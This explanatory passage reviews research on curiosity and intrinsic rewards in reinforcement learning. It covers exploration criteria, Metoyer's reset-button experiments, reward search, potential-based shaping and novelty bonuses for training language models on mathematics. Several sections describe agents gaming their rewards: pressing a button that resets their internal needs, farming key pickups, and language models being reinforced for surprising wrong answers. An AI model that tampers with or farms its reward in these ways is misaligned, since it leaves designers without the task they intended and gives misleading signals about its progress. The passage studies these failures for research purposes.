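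Strong discounting would reverse the preference for stages, because the second and third bits arrive later. The returns in the paper imply that the Absolute reward favours the stages once γ exceeds about 0.56, and the Hellinger reward once γ exceeds about 0.85. When γ is 0.9 or higher, every optimal policy for either reward gives up the fourth bit. There are only sixteen worlds, each equally likely, so this loss cannot be explained by a remote possibility that an average would ignore.

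On the alarm machine, the same two rewards favour inspection at every discount factor and even in the undiscounted limit, where information gain and Brier each produce a tie. An engineer who tested only the alarm would have judged them the best of the four.

The result is compatible with a 2013 guarantee from Orseau and colleagues, who showed that their information-gain agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. According to Viteri and colleagues, that guarantee concerns what could still happen from the agent's present position. In the four-bit environment, an agent that has received three bits sees only a constant output from then on, which it can predict perfectly whatever it does. It still does not know what the other first action would have revealed. The newer standard counts that lost opportunity because it always compares policies from the start.

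Schmidhuber's compression progress has a different problem. In another of the paper's environments, one button reveals an unknown bit about the world and a second returns the result of a coin toss. After the agent's first press, the machine repeats the same answer forever. Both buttons therefore produce the same kind of data, a random bit followed by endless copies of it. If the compressor has no information about which button is informative, any given policy scores the same whichever way the buttons are connected. In at least one of the two arrangements, a policy that presses the uninformative button first is therefore among the highest-scoring.

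This result is weaker than the ones for surprise. It shows that one of the policies that maximise the reward is bad, but others may inspect the right button, and a compressor that modelled how the buttons were connected might score the policies differently. It also shows why an agent can find patterns without finding out about the world even with unlimited computing power, whereas the earlier objection about pseudorandom strings depended on a limit.

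### When information gain rewards every improvement

The undiscounted tie disappears if there are finitely many worlds and the agent gives each a probability above zero. Viteri and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a policy that explores strictly better always earns more total information gain. The same holds for the Brier reward. If some policy can reproduce the histories of every other policy, the best policies for these rewards are exactly the ones that can do this.

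The proof relies on a link between average and worst-case error. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.01 means that the errors add up to 0.16, so no single world can have an error above 0.16. So if the average error goes to zero, the worst-case error does too. This doesn't follow in the alarm environment, because the agent's probabilities for later rings shrink towards zero, so a large error in one of those worlds barely affects the average.

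Suppose instead that an alarm that has not rung by the twentieth alarm step never will, which leaves only 21 worlds. By waiting twenty alarm steps, an agent that plays can learn everything the inspection report would have told it. Playing then explores as well as inspecting by the researchers' standard, so the undiscounted tie is correct. An engineer who wanted the answer quickly would still prefer inspection, but would have to use discounting or a time limit to express that.

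Total information gain also rewards every improvement in an infinite collection of worlds if the collection includes the worlds that its members approach, every world has a probability above zero, and the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. The alarm environment's collection does not meet the first condition. As the delay grows, the machine behaves more and more like one that reports "yes, it will ring" and then stays silent for ever. The collection contains no such machine, because its report would be false.

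These results assume that the agent has a correct list of possible worlds and updates its beliefs perfectly. Agents that learn from images meet neither assumption, so the theorem does not contradict Mantiuk's finding that an agent rewarded with a learned version of information gain fixated on moving walls.

### A score built from the standard

For other collections of worlds, Viteri and colleagues construct a score directly from their comparison of histories. They take an endless list of short experiments that an agent could run from the start, chosen so that every possible short experiment has a close match on the list. For each experiment j, let ℓⱼ be the smallest worst-case error with which a policy π can eventually reproduce its results. The score is

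J(π) = 1 − Σ wⱼ ℓⱼ(π),

where the weights wⱼ are all positive and add up to 1. If one policy explores strictly better than another, none of its errors is larger and at least one is smaller, so its score must be higher. This works for any collection of worlds, provided that the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations.

The weights matter when no policy can learn everything. In one example, an agent faces two unknown bits, and its first action reveals the bit it picks and destroys its chance of seeing the other. By the standard, an agent that always reads the first bit explores no better or worse than one that always reads the second, since neither can reproduce the other's results. The choice between them therefore depends on the weights.

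More seriously, no algorithm can compute this score for every policy. Suppose two worlds differ by one bit, and at each step the agent can reveal the bit or wait. For any computer program, there is a policy that waits while simulating the program and reveals the bit if the program ever stops. The policy's next action is always easy to compute, but its score depends on whether the program ever stops, because revealing the bit after any finite delay scores as highly as revealing it at once.

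An algorithm that could accurately compute the score for all such policies could also tell whether any program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The same argument shows that no general method can compute any score that meets the researchers' standard and ranks revealing the bit above always waiting. The problem arises because the standard does not penalise delay. This result does not prevent anyone from finding a good policy, and in this example an agent can reveal the bit immediately.

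The researchers also tried simplified, computable versions on 22 small collections of four or eight worlds. For each collection they calculated a three-step policy that minimised the average error in reproducing all 128 possible three-step plans. They then measured its error on the hardest of 32,768 four-step plans. In 18 of the collections this policy did better than one chosen for the Brier reward. It tied in two and did worse in two.

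The researchers designed the comparison after inspecting the cases, so those numbers are weaker evidence than they look. In an earlier benchmark, for which they had set the criterion for success in advance, a related score never beat Brier, tying five times and losing five times.

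## Need-based rewards with a reset button, written by hand and found by search

In the alarm environment, an agent could earn the maximum reward and still explore badly. A learning program can also fail when the highest-earning policy is the one the designer wanted, by settling on another policy that earns less and is worse for the designer.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) describes a case of this and supports it with an unusually clear calculation. The November 2026 preprint has one author and has not been peer reviewed. Starting with the third of five rounds of experiments, Metoyer wrote down predictions before training and recorded a digital fingerprint of each file, although only Metoyer attests to the timing. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed, and the preprint reports all of them.

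### Three needs and a drive

The reward imitates hunger, which builds up over time and goes away when an animal eats. Researchers call such rewards homeostatic because an agent earns them by bringing internal quantities back towards a set level. Metoyer's version, the satiation reward, has three needs called explore, grasp and open. Each is a number between 0 and 1 that starts every episode at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount each step.

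A view that the agent has not yet seen in the episode lowers the explore need by 0.1. Picking up an object empties the grasp need, and opening or closing a door empties the open need. The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and the reward is the fall in the drive:

D = h²(explore) + h²(grasp) + h²(open)

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

At the start of an episode, the drive is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75. Ignoring the growth of the needs, picking up a key gives a reward of 0.25, and the first new view gives 0.25 − 0.16, or 0.09. If nothing relieves the needs, the drive rises and the reward is negative.

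Only the explore need is a curiosity reward by Berlyne's criterion, since it compares the current view with earlier ones regardless of what the views show. The grasp and open needs depend on particular events that Metoyer chose because they are steps towards solving the tasks.

The agents trained on two MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. An agent that succeeds at step t of a possible T receives a task reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, so a quick solution earns almost 1. The total reward in training was the sum of the task reward and the satiation reward.

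### Why the satiation reward has a ceiling

Over an episode of T steps, the satiation rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T.

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The final drive D_T cannot be negative, so no policy can collect more than D₀, which is 0.75.

Discounting does not raise this limit. With a discount factor γ, the total becomes

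D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²D_T₋₁) − γᵀ⁻¹D_T,

and everything after D₀ either subtracts something or is zero.

Metoyer then gave the agents a reset button by changing MiniGrid's "done" action, which otherwise does nothing in these tasks, to set all three needs to zero. The reward formula stayed the same, so pressing the button at the start of an episode earned the full 0.75.

The table follows an agent whose needs grow by 1/160 per step and which sees nothing new while it waits. It leaves out discounting.

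| What the agent does | Each need afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at the start | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Presses again immediately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Waits 16 steps | 0.1 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.72 |
| Presses again | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

Pressing the reset button again gives no reward because the first press has already reset the needs to zero. Waiting for them to grow doesn't help, since the agent loses exactly as much during the wait as it regains from the next press. A noisy television is also a source of reward that the agent controls, but a prediction-error reward function rewards the agent every time it changes the channel.

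If the satiation reward were the agent's only reward, pressing the button at every step would be a degenerate optimum, since it would collect the full 0.75 and no policy could do better. But the agents could also earn a task reward of nearly 1, and because of the ceiling, no amount of pressing could make up for losing that reward. One might therefore expect the button to do little damage.

### What happened when the agents had the button

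Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded in an average of at least 90% of episodes over the last tenth of training.

The DoorKey experiment used two growth rates for the needs. It also switched advantage normalisation, an optional part of PPO, on and off. PPO estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and advantage normalisation rescales those estimates within each small batch of experience.

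| Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Total | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In KeyCorridor, agents with the satiation reward solved the task in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the runs with it. Agents trained on the task reward alone also solved it every time, so the task itself was easy for PPO.

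DoorKey was harder. With normalisation on, the task reward alone succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the satiation reward with the slower growth rate raised this to 20. Also adding the button, which let agents fill the satisfaction signal themselves, lowered it to 1, fewer than with the task reward alone.

In DoorKey, the agents that failed still fetched the key in most episodes (73–92%) but rarely went on to open the door (14–17%). By the last tenth of training, their choices among the seven actions were close to random. They were then pressing the button on 6% to 27% of steps, depending on the setting, compared with about 14% for an agent choosing at random. Metoyer therefore describes PPO as having failed to learn the task while its rate of pressing adjusted to the growth of the needs, rather than as having learned to tamper.

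### Solving the task would have earned more

A failed episode earns no task reward, so its total reward can't exceed 0.75. To compare this with successful episodes, Metoyer generated 200 layouts of each task and had a program find the shortest solution to each. In DoorKey, these solutions took 9 to 26 steps, with a median of 17.

Suppose an agent presses the button once and then follows a 17-step route. It reaches the goal at step 18 and receives a task reward of about 0.97, which is worth 0.82 after discounting at 0.99 per step. Adding the 0.75 from the button gives a return of about 1.57, minus a small amount for the growth of the needs. In every setting with a button, and on every sampled layout, the best route of this kind returned at least 1.46. These best routes used the button once or twice and still solved the task. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents on the same layouts,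 their returns averaged about 0.7.

For agents without the button, a solving route also beat the 0.75 ceiling on every layout at every growth rate used in training. At the fastest rate in DoorKey, though, some routes beat it only if the agent dropped the key once and picked it up again.

Metoyer made these calculations after the experiments, and they assume that the whole layout is known. The agents saw only a seven-by-seven patch of squares, so they might have been unable to follow a policy that relies on the full layout. The runs without the button make this unlikely. With the slower growth rate and normalisation on, those agents typically solved DoorKey in about 20 steps, and by the end of training they almost never chose the "done" action. The same policies would therefore have behaved the same way with a working button, and would have earned about 0.97 from the task on top of their satiation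 reward. An agent with this view and this network could have followed a better policy, but PPO did not find it.

Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent acting at random presses the button about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps its needs low and should already earn most of the 0.75. Each press is rewarded immediately, but a random agent rarely reaches the goal, so the learning algorithm receives many small signals about pressing the button and very few about solving the task. The logs are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with a button reached the goal at least once, typically within about the first 27,000 steps, but almost none learned to reach it reliably.

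The program that detected events also had a flaw. It missed door openings during the first training episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the environment, and it ignored pickups and door changes on the last step of every episode. The ceiling holds no matter which events the program detects, but Metoyer could not say how much the flaw affected learning.

### Charging for each press

In the last round, Metoyer subtracted a small amount from the reward each time the agent pressed the button. These runs used DoorKey with the slower growth rate and normalisation on.

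| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

The cost of pressing the button had little effect on the best possible return. In a smaller grid with only the grasp and open needs, Metoyer calculated that the button was worth only 0.012 to an agent that behaved perfectly. Such an agent would stop pressing once the cost exceeded about 0.0114, and would reach the goal whether or not pressing had a cost.

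The size of the penalty mattered much more for a poor policy. At 0.01 per press, the agents pressed about 27 times an episode, which subtracted 0.27 from the 0.75 and left them with a net gain without solving anything. At 0.1, the same 27 presses would have subtracted 2.7. The higher penalty may have worked because it turned aimless behaviour into a net loss while taking almost nothing from the best policy.

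The result contradicted Metoyer's registered prediction that, with a penalty of 0.1, the agents would keep pressing the button and only 3 of the 20 runs would solve the task. The agents did learn more slowly with that penalty than agents without a button.

### The same behaviour under two rewards

Pressing the button is tampering, because it changes the needs that the reward function reads without the agent doing anything in the world that those needs were meant to track. Metoyer separates this from farming, in which the agent repeats a real event for the reward. An agent that repeatedly drops a key and picks it up again is farming, since each pickup relieves the grasp need.

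Some agents without a button did farm in DoorKey when their needs grew quickly and normalisation was on. The number that farmed rose from 0 of 20 at a growth rate of 1/160 to 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30. None farmed with normalisation off. In KeyCorridor, farming appeared early in training and almost always faded.

These agents lost reward by farming. While they kept the grasp need low, the other two needs rose almost to their maximum of 1. In recordings of the farming agents with the fastest-growing needs, the satiation reward was between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode. On the sampled layouts, no farming policy did as well as the best route to the goal.

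Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for each event, with no needs and no limit on repeats. Agents farmed this bonus in all 20 runs, picking up objects about 297 times an episode and collecting a total bonus of about 77. The task reward was at most 1, so an agent that went straight to the goal would have earned far less.

Both kinds of agent drop a key and pick it up again. With the fixed bonus, this behaviour earned far more than solving the task, which is good evidence that the reward was badly chosen. With the satiation reward, it earned less than solving the task, which shows that PPO did badly at collecting that reward. An observer can tell the two cases apart only by comparing what the agent earned with what another policy could have earned.

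The third step of the argument from failures to motivation is that the failed policy succeeds as measured by the reward itself. This is false for the agents in DoorKey with a button. They did badly by the combined reward they were trained on, so a critic can call them failures without using any other standard. Such a failure therefore can't show that the combined reward was a stand-in for something else.

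Most reports of stuck agents lack this comparison, including Burda and colleagues' report on a maze with a television. The slow learning there might therefore reflect either what the combined reward favoured or a weakness in the training.

### Choosing a reward for a limited agent

An engineer might reply that the distinction makes no practical difference, because a reward that her learning program cannot use is bad even if a perfect agent would do well with it. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turns this idea into a definition. It distinguishes between the reward, which the agent learns from, and a fitness measure, which scores the agent's whole life. Fitness would be reproductive success in nature, but a machine's designer can choose any measure.

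The optimal reward r* is the one that gives a particular agent the highest average fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)],

where the search runs over all the reward functions the agent could use. F is the fitness measure, and h is the history of everything that happens when the agent learns with a given reward in an environment drawn from some collection. The same fitness measure can have different optimal rewards for different agents, since each learns in its own way.

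By this definition, the satiation reward with a free button is a poor reward for PPO in DoorKey, because it led to far fewer solutions than the task reward alone. This holds even though solving the task would have maximised the satiation reward. The definition evaluates a reward and a learner together, so it cannot be used to tell which one caused the poor result.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives a simple example in which the best reward differs from the fitness measure. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps on a three-by-three grid that consists of three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when they are on the same square. After the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten.

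The bird learns a model of its world and, at each step, takes the action that the model predicts will earn the most reward. The model uses only the bird's current observations to predict what happens next, but the worm's location also depends on where the bird has recently been. The model therefore predicts food in places where the bird has found it before, and the bird gets stuck.

The researchers searched for the best weighted sum of two rewards. The first gave the bird 1 for eating a worm. The second gave it 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after one step earns 0 and after ten steps earns 0.9, so the second reward favours actions the bird has not taken recently in the same situation.

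| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on less recent actions | Worms eaten (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for the actual objective did much worse than one moving at random. The best reward put most of its weight on variety, which sent the bird up and down the corridors systematically. This kept the bird searching even though its model still predicted food in the wrong places. Potential-based shaping could not have done this, because it adds a bonus that never changes which policy is best, and the best policy according to the bird's model was to stay stuck.

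Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic rewards largely compensate for such limits. An agent with enough time, a full view of its world and a good enough learning method could eventually do as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. In a case like the bird's, a curiosity reward is useful because it departs from the designer's measure.

The amount of extra reward can need careful setting, as in the 2009 paper's experiment with an agent that needed food and water. Only eating counted towards fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. All those that did better than the best reward based on eating alone penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, with the reward only 0.04 lower when the agent was both hungry and thirsty than when it was only hungry. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but it spent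 so much time drinking that it ate too little.

In both papers, an automated search found the rewards without being set up to look for curiosity or thirst. This is the basis for the papers' claim that the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation is, in the 2010 paper's words, "one of degree". Eating contributes to reproductive success fairly directly and childhood play less directly, but both are only predictors of it.

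If this is right, the proxy claim applies to much more than curiosity. Hunger is also a proxy for something evolution selected for, so showing that a curiosity reward is a proxy does not distinguish it from other inborn motives. The bird's two rewards still differ under Berlyne's criterion, since the one for less recent actions is intrinsic and the one for eating is not.

### A reward found by search

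If a search can produce rewards suited to a particular learner, it might also produce one that survives a reset button. Metoyer (2026) tested this in a second preprint, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, which is also sole-authored and not peer reviewed. This time, Metoyer put the search plan and the final tests in a public, timestamped repository before any search results existed.

The candidate rewards again had needs that grow, but the needs now corresponded to four general events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief per event and a refill rate, so a candidate was a list of twelve numbers. Weights could be negative, which allowed a candidate to penalise an event.

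Two search methods each produced 120 candidates. One drew them at random. The other, CMA-ES, generates candidates in batches and uses each batch's scores to choose the next batch. Metoyer trained PPO agents on every candidate, three times on each of two tasks, and then retrained the best three from each method with new random seeds, for a total of 1,560 training runs.

The fitness measure, which Metoyer calls the area of the training curve, was the agent's average success rate over all of training, so a reward scored well if agents learned the task early and kept solving it. The final evaluation tested the winning rewards on the two training tasks and on a larger version of KeyCorridor that the search had never used. Each figure below is an average over 20 runs.

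| Reward added to the task reward | Larger KeyCorridor (unseen) | DoorKey | UnlockPickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by CMA-ES | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Found by random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Handwritten satiation reward | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |
| Count-based bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| None | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |

The reward from CMA-ES helped agents on the unseen task, where agents trained on the task reward alone learned almost nothing. It beat the reward from random search there, but two predictions that it would also do so on the training tasks failed. These comparisons involve only one winning reward from each search method, so they can't show which method is better in general.

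The handwritten reward did much better on the unseen task, solving it in all 20 runs compared with 4 for the CMA-ES reward. It had the advantage that Metoyer had set its grasp and open needs in KeyCorridor to respond only to keys and to the door that starts out locked. With the CMA-ES reward, agents were rewarded for a door only once per episode, for the first one of any kind they opened. The larger KeyCorridor has several doors, so agents may have used up this reward before they reached the locked one, although Metoyer did not test this. In UnlockPickup, where the handwritten reward had no such settings, it did much worse than either searched reward.

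The last test retrained agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward, with and without a free reset button. The reward's four weights were all positive and summed to about 2.56. With each need at 0.5, pressing the button at the start of an episode would give a reward of 2.56 × 0.25, or 0.64, which is also the maximum for this reward. Because this was positive, the registered prediction was that learning would collapse.

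With the button, the average area fell from 0.829 to 0.136 and the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. The task reward alone had produced 0.286 in the main evaluation, so the reward found by search again seems to have been worse than no added reward when there was a button. However, that comparison used different random seeds, and Metoyer registered no test for it.

The agents gained very little from the button. Over training, the searched reward averaged 0.637 per episode with it and 0.592 without it, a difference of 0.045, while a quick solution to the task was worth almost 1. The preprint does not repeat the check on sampled layouts, but the ceiling allows a rough calculation. An agent that pressed once and then took 26 steps to the goal, the longest of the shortest routes in the earlier sample, would have a discounted return of nearly 1.4. An agent that failed could get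 at most 0.64, so this collapse, too, looks like a failure of the learner.

None of the search's training runs included a working reset button, so rewards that could withstand one gained no advantage in score. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the environments used for a search, but has not yet tested whether a search would then find a reward that both helps PPO learn and withstands the button.

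## Curiosity bonuses kept subordinate to a task

An engineer who adds a curiosity bonus to a task reward usually wants it to speed up learning. The policy that earns the most total reward should still be one that does best at the task. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that bonuses of one particular form guarantee this for any task.

### Bonuses that cancel

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes two failures from the 1990s. A soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. A bicycle-riding robot rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles without reaching it. It collected reward on every lap because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away.

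Potential-based shaping adds the missing charge. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and a move from s to s′ earns a bonus of

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose states A, B and C form a loop, with potentials of 0, 2 and 5, and γ is 1. The table compares this bonus with an ordinary novelty bonus of 1/√N for the Nth arrival in a state.

| Move | Potential-based bonus | Novelty bonus, 1st lap | Novelty bonus, 100th lap |
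|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B to C | +3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| C to A | −5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Whole lap | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |

Now suppose that A has an exit and that each step in the loop reduces task reward by 0.05. Leaving at once is then the best policy for the task. It remains the best policy with the potential-based bonus, because a lap reduces task reward by 0.15 and adds no net bonus. With the novelty bonus, another lap increases total reward until the agent has completed about 400.

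The same cancellation works with discounting. Over N steps the bonuses add up to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent cannot change its starting state. The first term shrinks to zero if the agent runs forever, but it matters if episodes end. An agent in the loop could stop at C and keep a bonus of 5. Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode removes this loophole. Metoyer's satiation reward has nearly the same form, with the drive as a negative potential.

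A bonus that cancels out can still help, because it arrives earlier than the task reward. Ng and his colleagues suggested setting each state's potential to its true long-run value, where the designer knows it. Wiewiora later proved that this kind of shaping is equivalent to giving the agent well-chosen initial value estimates.

### Repaying a curiosity bonus

The 1999 proof does not cover curiosity bonuses because it requires the potential to depend only on the current state. A prediction error also depends on what the agent has seen before and on a network that keeps changing. Forbes and colleagues give the agent its bonuses as usual, then cancel them with a penalty on the last step of the episode. With γ at 1, an agent that has earned bonuses of 3, 2 and 1 receives −6 at the end. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for each bonus grows with the number of steps since the agent received it, so a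 bonus of 1 from a hundred steps earlier adds about 2.73 to the penalty.

When the agent chooses an action, the deduction for its earlier bonuses is already fixed, and any bonus the action brings will be deducted later, so the choice cannot change the total. The proof requires episodes that end and a bonus that depends only on what has happened so far. Prediction errors and visit counts qualify, but empowerment generally doesn't, because it depends on actions the agent has yet to take.

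If a later penalty cancels the bonus so that no policy can gain from it, the bonus can guide an agent only until the agent learns to connect the two. Forbes and colleagues therefore regard the long delay between them as useful. But a single large penalty at the end can also teach the agent that late states are bad, even though it may need to explore those states. To address this, they tried subtracting the running average from each bonus, so that bonuses and penalties both average about zero, and cancelling each bonus after one or ten steps.

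They tested these versions on an eight-by-eight DoorKey grid, with a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a square in an episode. At γ = 0.995, an agent that waits one step before heading for the goal loses at most 0.005 of the task reward. With α at 0.025, the fourth visit to a square still earns a bonus of 0.00625, so the agent can gain by delaying. The table gives results for these settings after 10 million training steps.

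| Bonus | Training steps to converge (millions) | Steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not converge | – |
| Ordinary | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | Did not converge | – |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after ten steps, average subtracted | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after one step, average subtracted | 1.67 | 37.5 |

The agent with the ordinary bonus took about 24 more steps to reach the goal than the best agents in the table, as the calculation suggests it might. The simplest repayment scheme failed completely. Its theoretical guarantee concerns which policy is best, and PPO did not find that policy. PPO also failed to find the better policy in Metoyer's experiments. The reported spread covers 16 parallel copies of the environment, not repeated training runs, so the table is weak evidence about which repayment delay is best.

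A second test used a small grid beside a cliff, where the agent did not need a bonus. It found the 13-step route in about 500 episodes with the task reward alone, but took around 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards with a bonus from random network distillation. Forbes and colleagues call this a textbook case of the noisy television problem, but nothing in the grid was random, so the bonus must have distracted the agent in some other way. In a version 50 columns wide, where they expected curiosity to matter much more, the agent without a bonus still finished among the best.

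### Potentials for a state of knowledge

In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) make the potential depend on what the agent knows. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) describes learning using a state that includes the agent's whole history of observations, actions and rewards. The bonus is γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁), where h is the history and the potential φ might be the number of different places visited so far.

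In their example of why knowledge is worth something, a caterpillar sits on a weed that provides 21 units of food per step. There is a 10% chance that a nearby bush provides 150 per step; otherwise it provides nothing. Each move between the plants uses up 5 units. With γ at 0.95, staying on the weed forever is worth 420, while trying the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth about 600. An agent that plans for its own learning will therefore explore without any curiosity bonus.

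Many common algorithms don't plan this way. They compare fixed policies using current beliefs, under which moving to the bush permanently is worth only 280, so a caterpillar using such an algorithm would stay on the weed and never find out what the bush offers. On this account, a curiosity bonus compensates for the algorithm not counting the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues define that value as the extra task reward an ideal learner could expect from its present position because of what it has observed. The noisy television's pictures have no value by this definition, because they don't help the agent earn more task reward.

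They prove two results. The first concerns meta-learning, where one program trains another to be a good learner. If the outer program receives a bonus of this form, the learning algorithm that is best with the bonus is also best without it. No other form of bonus guarantees this for every problem. In their test, the inner learner had ten pulls on two levers that gave rewards with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. An ordinary bonus for pulling whichever lever gave the first reward led to learners that stuck with the worse lever after one lucky win. When the researchers used the same quantity as a potential, training was faster and still reached the best strategy.

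Ordinary reinforcement learning needs stronger conditions. The potential must have an upper limit and must never fall during training. Then, for any margin ε, a policy that maximises the combined reward will, after some point in training, earn a task reward within ε of the best possible. This holds because a potential that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually almost stop rising, so no policy can gain much from it. The theorem does not specify when this point comes, and the agent may still neglect the task before then. The theorem also assumes that episodes have equal length, so an episode that ends early must include the bonuses that would have followed.

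With 100 levers, for instance, φ can be the number the agent has tried. Once it has tried them all, φ stays at 100. If γ is 0.9, the bonus is then −10 per step whichever lever the agent pulls, so only the task reward differs between levers.

A more realistic test used Mountain Car, in which a car has to back up one side of a valley to gain enough speed to climb the other. PPO agents rewarded for their distance from the bottom learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using distance as an ordinary potential prevented this but did not help them learn. The greatest distance reached so far worked better as a potential because rolling back did not lower it. Agents using it reached the goal sooner than agents without a bonus.

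Lidayan and colleagues also converted the curiosity reward of Pathak and colleagues. They used a fixed model's error on each state as one potential, and the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples as another. Watching television cannot keep improving that accuracy. In a row of eight states with a television near the start and a reward at the far end, agents with a large enough ordinary curiosity bonus reliably ended up watching television. Agents with the converted version learned to reach the reward, and did so sooner than agents with no bonus. However, the researchers had set the fixed model's errors by hand to be largest in the half of the row containing the reward. The test shows that the conversion removed the trap, but gives less evidence about how well it would guide exploration when nobody knows where to look.

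### Surprising answers from language models

Language models can also explore too little. In a common method of training them on mathematics, the model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker scores the final results, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Over time, the model may settle on a narrow range of methods.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, give the model a bonus for answers that it considered unlikely. For an answer of T tokens, which are words or parts of words, the measure is

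B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, earlier tokens),

where q is the problem and π is the model's own probability for each token. This is the average surprisal of the model's own writing. A maze agent has to find a television to watch, but a language model can produce surprising text anywhere.

For answers of a fixed length, the average value of B is the entropy of the model's choices, which is highest when every token is equally likely. With 100,000 possible tokens and natural logarithms, a model choosing uniformly at random would score about 11.5. The policy that maximizes this bonus alone therefore writes gibberish. Dai and colleagues warn that an unconstrained bonus might encourage surprising but poor answers, but they do not report a model doing this.

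Their total reward is

r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They set κ to 3 and α to 1, and lowered ω during training. With ω at 1, a correct answer earns between 1 and 1.33 and a wrong one between −1 and −0.67. However surprising a wrong answer is, it can never earn as much as a correct one.

The cap does not remove the incentive. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group consists of two wrong answers with rewards of −0.9 and −0.7, these become −1 and +1, and training reinforces the more surprising mistake. On problems the model never solves, the small bonus can therefore become the whole learning signal.

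Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, and tested it on four sets of competition-style problems. The bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The bonus also helped the model stay more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that ordinary training gradually erased.

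These gains depended on reducing the bonus later in training. When its weight stayed constant, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the weight high at first and then cut it abruptly.

*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards novelty only when the final answer is correct. A second program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the bonus is 1 minus the answer's similarity to the most similar earlier or parallel answer. A correct answer with a similarity of 0.9 therefore gets a bonus of 0.1. The researchers add the bonus after the group rescaling, so it cannot turn a wrong answer into a relative success. If every answer in a group is correct, the task reward does not distinguish between them, and the bonus favours the more unusual ones.

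On six mathematics benchmarks, the full method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 47.1% to 52.0%. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 66.4% to 73.2%. Part of these gains came from a second technique, which restarts hard problems from promising partial solutions. The novelty bonus alone reached 51.1% and 70.6% on the same two measures. The full method raised the accuracy of a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, by only one percentage point.

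Hu and colleagues also varied the weight on novelty while keeping the restarts.

| Weight on novelty | Accuracy, one attempt (%) | Solved within 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

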